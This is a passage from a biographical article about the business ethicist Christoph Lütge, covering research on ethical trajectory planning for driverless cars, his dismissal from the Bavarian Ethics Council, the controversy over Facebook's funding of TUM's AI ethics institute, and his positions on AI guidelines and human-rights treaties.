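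Among the hundred highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risk to others was clearly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars because a collision hurts them more. In the accidents that occurred in the simulations, harm to people outside the car was about the same under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in their risk model and to the small number of accidents. The test therefore supports the claim that the planner redistributes calculated risk, but it is much weaker evidence that fewer people would be injured.

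Geisslinger and colleagues note that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to sell such cars. If only one company offered the fairer planner, it could lose customers, so order ethics would recommend a common rule for the whole industry. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus. They also say that different countries or even individuals may want different settings, though letting each buyer choose would again give manufacturers a reason to sell cars that put passengers first.

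A later test suggests that the weights matter. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) ran the Munich planner in 2,000 scenarios alongside their own version, which gave more weight to total risk and used a different method to predict how others would move. The original completed 70.7 per cent of the scenarios and theirs completed 78 per cent. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16 on their scale, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect that the extra weight on total risk caused the rise, but they changed two things at once, so their test cannot establish the cause. As with route A, total harm was lower but those already most exposed faced more danger.

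### Risk from other people's point of view

A driverless car that cuts in from a driver's blind spot may correctly calculate that it has enough room, but this calculation leaves out the danger to the driver, who has not seen it coming. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how well each road user can predict the car's movements, and calculate the risk from that person's point of view as well as the car's.

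They compared three settings in 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and motorway driving. The egoistic setting counted only the risk from the car's own point of view, the altruistic setting counted only the risk from other people's, and the collective setting averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting did worst overall, exposing the car to much more risk without consistently protecting others better than the collective setting did.

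In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set other people's uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate or high, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. As in the Munich tests, the simulated vehicles did not react to the car. The percentages therefore measure calculated risk and do not yet forecast injuries.

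Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise an earlier planner, evidently the Munich one, for ignoring how road users differ in how severely a collision would harm them and in what they can foresee. The first criticism seems mistaken, since Geisslinger and colleagues calculate harm separately for each party, as in the example of the car and the lorry. The second is sound, because the Munich planner accounts for the car's uncertainty about other people but not for their uncertainty about the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention a published comment that the planner's principles can conflict. Routes A and B show that they can, but this is a reason to set the weights openly rather than to rely on a single principle.

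### Other advisory posts

Lütge has sat on the scientific board of AI4People, a European forum on the ethics of AI, since 2018. Through the forum, he led the writing of guidelines for the car industry, published in 2021. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the guidelines to support putting safety before speed and comfort, and treating pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles.

He became an external member of the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology in Prague in 2019 and joined the academic committee of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance in Beijing in 2021. The International Society of Business, Economics, and Ethics elected him to its executive committee in 2017. He has also been vice-chairman of the Bavarian construction industry association's ethics committee.

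### The Bavarian Ethics Council

His appointment to the Bavarian Ethics Council ended in a public dispute. The state cabinet set up the council on 1 October 2020 to advise the premier, Markus Söder, and his government. The Bayerische Staatskanzlei (state chancellery) lists nine women and nine men as members in its *Bericht aus der Kabinettssitzung* (2020), including Lütge, with the former Protestant regional bishop Susanne Breit-Keßler as chair. Only the chair was paid, at €1,000 a month. The council took over the work of an earlier bioethics commission and added business ethics, ecology, digitalisation, artificial intelligence and the consequences of the coronavirus crisis. According to the chancellery, it would work independently and could take up subjects on its own initiative.

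At the same meeting, the cabinet tightened the rules on private parties and on collecting restaurant guests' contact details. It said its most important goal was to prevent another general lockdown. But infections kept rising, and Germany closed restaurants and theatres in November and most shops and schools in December. Lütge publicly criticised the lockdowns, and in February 2021 the cabinet dismissed him from the council.

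The government and the chair gave different reasons for Lütge's dismissal. A government spokesman said he had repeatedly made public statements incompatible with his responsibilities, Philippe Debionne reported in the *Berliner Zeitung*. The chair complained that he had given the impression that the council had authorised his personal opinions, according to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Lütge rejected this in interviews. He kept criticising the lockdown after his dismissal, Alexander Kissler reported in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

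The council's timetable is relevant to the chair's complaint. The council first met on 3 December 2020, and the earliest opinion listed on the Bayerische Staatskanzlei's later page, *Bayerischer Ethikrat*, dates from 10 June 2021. Lütge therefore could not have contradicted a published council opinion. But people who heard a member criticise the lockdown had no such opinion to compare his words with, so some could have taken them for the council's view.

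If that confusion was the main problem, a public clarification might have been enough. The spokesman's reason was broader and could also cover what Lütge said. Dismissing him for the content of his statements would be hard to reconcile with the independence the government had promised, unless that promise protected only the council as a body and not its members.

The later membership list again has eighteen names. Lütge and the philosopher Weyma Lübbe are no longer on it, and the new members are Christoph Ann, who teaches business law at TUM, and the doctor and science communicator Marlene Heckl. The council published an opinion on artificial intelligence in December 2022. In June 2023 it published another on the lessons of the pandemic for scientific advice to politicians.

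## The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, Facebook's money and his views on AI, 2019 to 2026

In January 2019 Facebook promised TUM $7.5 million, about €6.5 million, over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), with Lütge as its director. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, confirmed the gift to him and TUM's vice-president, Thomas Hofmann, at a technology conference in Munich, according to the IEAI's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*.

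Facebook needed to win back trust after admitting to the US Congress nine months earlier that Cambridge Analytica, a British firm, had gained access to the data of up to 87 million users. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Facebook's director of applied machine learning, announced the gift in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. He wrote that AI poses problems that industry cannot solve alone. He called the institute independent and the grant "initial", and said the institute would look for other funders. He added that Facebook might share tools and expertise with the researchers and looked forward to offering an industry perspective on their research proposals.

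TUM placed the institute inside its Munich Center for Technology in Society, which had studied the relations between science, technology and society since 2012. The centre then had four professorships and 58 research staff.

The institute opened on 7 October 2019, with the federal commissioner for digital affairs, Dorothee Bär, among the guests. It began with six projects costing about €2.3 million in all, which TUM described in a release that AIwire published as *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019):

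- The driving project set out to turn ethical theories into algorithms for driverless cars and test them in a simulator, much as the Munich trajectory planner later did.
- A medical project asked whether machine learning could, and should, help doctors with decisions such as whether to prescribe a drug.
- A third project would model how hate speech and fake news spread through social media, and ask who is responsible.
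- A fourth would test whether automated messages could persuade people who spread fake news to reconsider.
- The regulation project would study ways to certify AI software and make recommendations to policymakers.
- The last would look for ways to organise networked factories around the strengths and needs of workers, who can feel that the machines are constantly watching them.

Two of the six projects dealt with problems for which critics blamed Facebook. TUM even said, in describing the third, that the platforms' algorithms probably played an important role. Facebook's money evidently did not stop the institute from studying its donor's business, although in the fourth project it looked for a remedy in users' behaviour rather than in the platform's design.

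### The dispute over independence

Lütge defended the arrangement from the start. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), he said that "clear statements" on paper left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research, and that he would not have accepted the money otherwise. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. The institute would spend the grant on temporary posts for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, not permanent professorships, so it would be under less pressure to ask Facebook for more. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he called the money a gift with "no obligations whatsoever towards Facebook".

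The journalist Chris Köver argued in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* that Facebook's gift had already succeeded as marketing, since German news outlets had reported the company's commitment to ethics as soon as Sandberg announced it. Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, accused TUM of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing department. Alexander Filipović, who taught media ethics in Munich, was also concerned but said he trusted the university.

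Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology, who had worked with Lütge on guidelines for AI, warned universities about ethics washing. Ethics washing means paying for or displaying ethics work to look responsible or stave off regulation. Dignum said she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Paris, welcomed industry's investment in ethics research but said that funding an institute should not count as "absolution" for a company's possible responsibilities.

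Lütge answered, as he does about Shell's pipeline in the Philippines, that the motive does not matter if the result is good. If Facebook's reputation improved while the institute made algorithms fairer and systems safer for many people, he saw nothing unethical in the exchange. He set Facebook a condition of his own, that it could not simply hand over the money and carry on without acting on the findings. But he named no way of holding the company to this, though order ethics would normally ask for one.

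He also acknowledged that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to avoid regulation, but said Facebook had made clear that it was happy to accept government oversight. By that July, the Federal Office of Justice had fined Facebook in a dispute over how it applied Germany's law on illegal content in social networks. That dispute is a reason to look for evidence beyond the company's own statements, though it doesn't show that Facebook was unwilling to accept oversight in general.

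His reply also doesn't answer a broader objection. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), companies that fund research can shape public debate even if they never influence an individual scholar, because their money makes some people and questions more prominent than others. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' role in AI ethics with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, and see a significant conflict of interest. The comparison is good reason for suspicion, since private funding has biased research before, but it can't show that anyone at the IEAI changed a finding. The argument about public debate is harder for Lütge to answer, because it would hold even if all his researchers were free and honest.

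### The contract

In February 2019 members of the Left party also questioned the federal government about the contract. In its reply, which appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019), the government said that private money does not in itself call the independence of research into question, and that accepting it was TUM's own decision under Bavarian law. It added that it had taken no part in the talks and had no information about the agreement.

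Verena Osgyan of the Greens asked the Bavarian government about the institute twice. The state's science ministry first replied in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019) that the institute was completely independent and that Facebook could have no influence. In July Osgyan asked for the wording of the contract. The ministry repeated its assurances in *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019) and said that the government had no concerns. It also said that it did not have the exact text of the contract. It relied on what TUM had told it and on the university's codes of conduct for fundraising and research.

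The contract stayed confidential, but parts of it reached the press. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Facebook could stop paying at any time after the first instalment. Kreiss reported in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the agreement named Lütge as head of the institute and required TUM to get Facebook's written approval before appointing anybody else.

These terms are compatible with Lütge's claim that the institute could choose its own research. They are very hard to reconcile with TUM's statement at the opening, which the institute repeated in *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence officially opened*, that the donation was "not subject to any conditions or expectations". A requirement that a particular person run the institute is a condition. The university should have said that the donation had conditions, even though a donor may reasonably want to know who will spend its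 money and a company may not want to commit itself for five years.

Lütge's own theory helps in judging Facebook's right to stop paying. Suppose the researchers on the hate-speech project had found that Facebook's software was making the problem worse. They would have been free to publish, but their director would have known that Facebook could withhold the next instalment and that he might then have to let staff go. If Facebook paid in five equal instalments, each would be €1.3 million, and without other funding the six opening projects would already have needed a second one. Employing people on temporary contracts reduces the pressure to seek a new grant after five years, but does little about the pressure before then.

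Facebook also had a reason to keep paying after a critical study. Withdrawing the money would have embarrassed the company, probably at a cost well above €1.3 million. De la Beche opened his fossil collection because he feared for his reputation, and a company hoping to repair its own might hold back for the same reason. But this fear restrains a donor best when outsiders know the contract's terms and can see when the donor uses them. By keeping the contract confidential, TUM and Facebook weakened the safeguard that order ethics would have relied on most.

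Facebook's offer to comment on research proposals raises a similar problem, because it gives the company a chance to influence what researchers study. The Bavarian ministry, however, told parliament that any influence was out of the question. Researchers could ignore the comments, and Lütge said they would exchange views with others as well.

The 2019 announcements show what Facebook promised but not how much it eventually paid. They also name no second donor, although Lütge and Quiñonero Candela both said the institute would seek one.

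### The institute's work since

In 2021 TUM merged the Munich Center for Technology in Society into a new School of Social Sciences and Technology, which now includes the institute. The institute has since organised part of its work into three hubs, on finance, on psychology, and on space and defence. It also runs a conference series, the Responsible AI Forum, which met in 2021, 2023 and 2026. It takes part in a network on responsible AI in Africa. In January 2026 its alignAI project, on aligning AI with human values, held a winter school at the University of Copenhagen.

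The psychology hub studies how people talk, play and form bonds with artificial agents. Auxane Boch, who wrote her doctorate at Lütge's chair, leads it. In *Psyche.AI*, the institute lists research on social robots, video games and relationships with AI characters, and a continuing project on how to assess the psychological effects of systems that interact with people in different cultures.

One of its 2026 studies is a qualitative study of what experts think about people and machines working together on building sites, covering safety, trust, the division of tasks and the likely return on investment. Such a study can reveal problems that engineers would otherwise miss, but measuring whether the machines make a site safer would require accident figures or an experiment. Other researchers at the institute have used surveys and workshops. Lütge co-authored a survey in 2022 on how people judged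 the fairness of contact-tracing apps, and a workshop-based study in 2023 on who should be accountable for the decisions of AI systems.

The institute also presented its work on chatbots as partners in moral discussion through a play, *The Third Voice*, at the Amerikahaus in Munich in May 2025.

### From guidelines to treaties

When he took over the institute, Lütge wanted governments to be careful about regulating AI. In the DWIH interview he said that digital markets were still changing quickly, and that lawmakers should be sure a rule would achieve its aim before adopting it. Otherwise the rule might hold back innovation and the moral benefits he expected from it. He therefore favoured "ethical guidelines first", with all parts of society helping to write them.

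He did not oppose regulation in general. He thought the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, could increase trust in digital technology without slowing it down, and that a revised version might be a model for other parts of the world. He liked that the law gave people a relatively clear framework for selling their data. He also said no single company could settle who is accountable for an AI system, or how dependent on technology a society should become. Car manufacturers had told him much the same when he sat on the federal driving commission.

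Starting with guidelines is an odd recommendation from an order ethicist. In the example of the two factories, both would still earn more by polluting if the code had no penalties. Lütge could answer that the order framework includes informal rules such as industry codes, and that a bad law is worse than none while nobody yet understands the market. That is a good reason to delay legislation, but to be effective in the meantime, guidelines would still need some sanction, if only the loss of customers or reputation.

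Companies may also help write the guidelines. Only four of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group on AI were ethicists, and industry was heavily represented. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* recounts that industry representatives removed the "red lines", the uses of AI that the guidelines would have prohibited. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the result "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague". Guidelines can still be good when industry is involved. Carmakers took part in the driving commission, which still produced firm prohibitions, though it was advising a minister who could propose a law.

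Lütge wrote the student textbook *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2020) with Christoph Bartneck, Alan Wagner and Sean Welsh. A German edition came out in 2019. The English edition is free online and covers fairness, liability, privacy, driverless cars and military uses of AI.

The same year, he and Alexander Kriebitz, then his doctoral student, published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: A Business Ethical Assessment*. They ask what companies that develop or use AI owe to people under human rights standards, and whether the technology inherently conflicts with those rights. According to the Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics, the Business and Human Rights Journal awarded it the prize for best scholarly article of 2020. Human rights gave Lütge a standard that many governments had already accepted in treaties, which is helpful to him because he does not want to derive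 norms from a higher standpoint.

The institute later based its most ambitious proposal, a draft treaty, on human rights. In July 2024 it held a summit in Munich with Globethics, an ethics foundation, and afterwards published the draft in *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights*. More than 50 experts contributed to the draft, which is meant to start an international discussion. The following February, Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) called for a comprehensive framework under international law in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*. Caitlin Corrigan had edited books on AI ethics with Lütge.

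A treaty fits order ethics better than voluntary guidelines do. If one country stops its companies from selling surveillance software to repressive governments, companies elsewhere can take over the business, just as the honest builder loses contracts to a rival who avoids tax. A treaty could bind them all, but only if the states that profit from the trade sign it and somebody enforces it. The Munich draft binds no state, so for now it only proposes the kind of rules that Lütge's theory recommends.

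It is less certain that he has changed his mind since 2019. He may think AI has now matured enough for binding rules, or he may always have seen guidelines as a first step towards them. His institute's draft is also weaker evidence of his own opinion than a signed article would be.

In March 2025 Lütge took part in a consultation at Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights on whether an international AI bill of human rights is needed and feasible. One of the main topics was the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is meant to protect human rights and democracy. That November the law professor Yuval Shany published a white paper on the same question. *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025) begins with the good that AI could do for human rights by raising productivity and living standards, a point close to Lütge's own hopes for innovation. In August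 2025 Lütge also attended a meeting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, on a possible United Nations convention.

TUM also lists Lütge as a visiting researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2019 and as a distinguished visiting professor at the University of Tokyo since 2020.

His recent views on military AI and the EU's AI Act are harder to establish. He appeared on a panel about military AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. A year later he appeared at an event his institute organised at the conference, on deterrence in an age of cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. TUM's notices about these events describe the topics but not his arguments, and they do not include his opinion of the AI Act.

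The same is true of the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. In 2026 he was a guest on "Rebellious Machines – AI Out of Control", an episode of Daniel Stelter's economics podcast. According to TUM's summary, he discussed increasingly autonomous systems, responsibility, regulation and how to shape AI around human needs. The summary does not cover how likely he thinks a loss of control is or how he would prevent one. None of the books and articles since 2019 that TUM lists under his name mentions the problem in its title.
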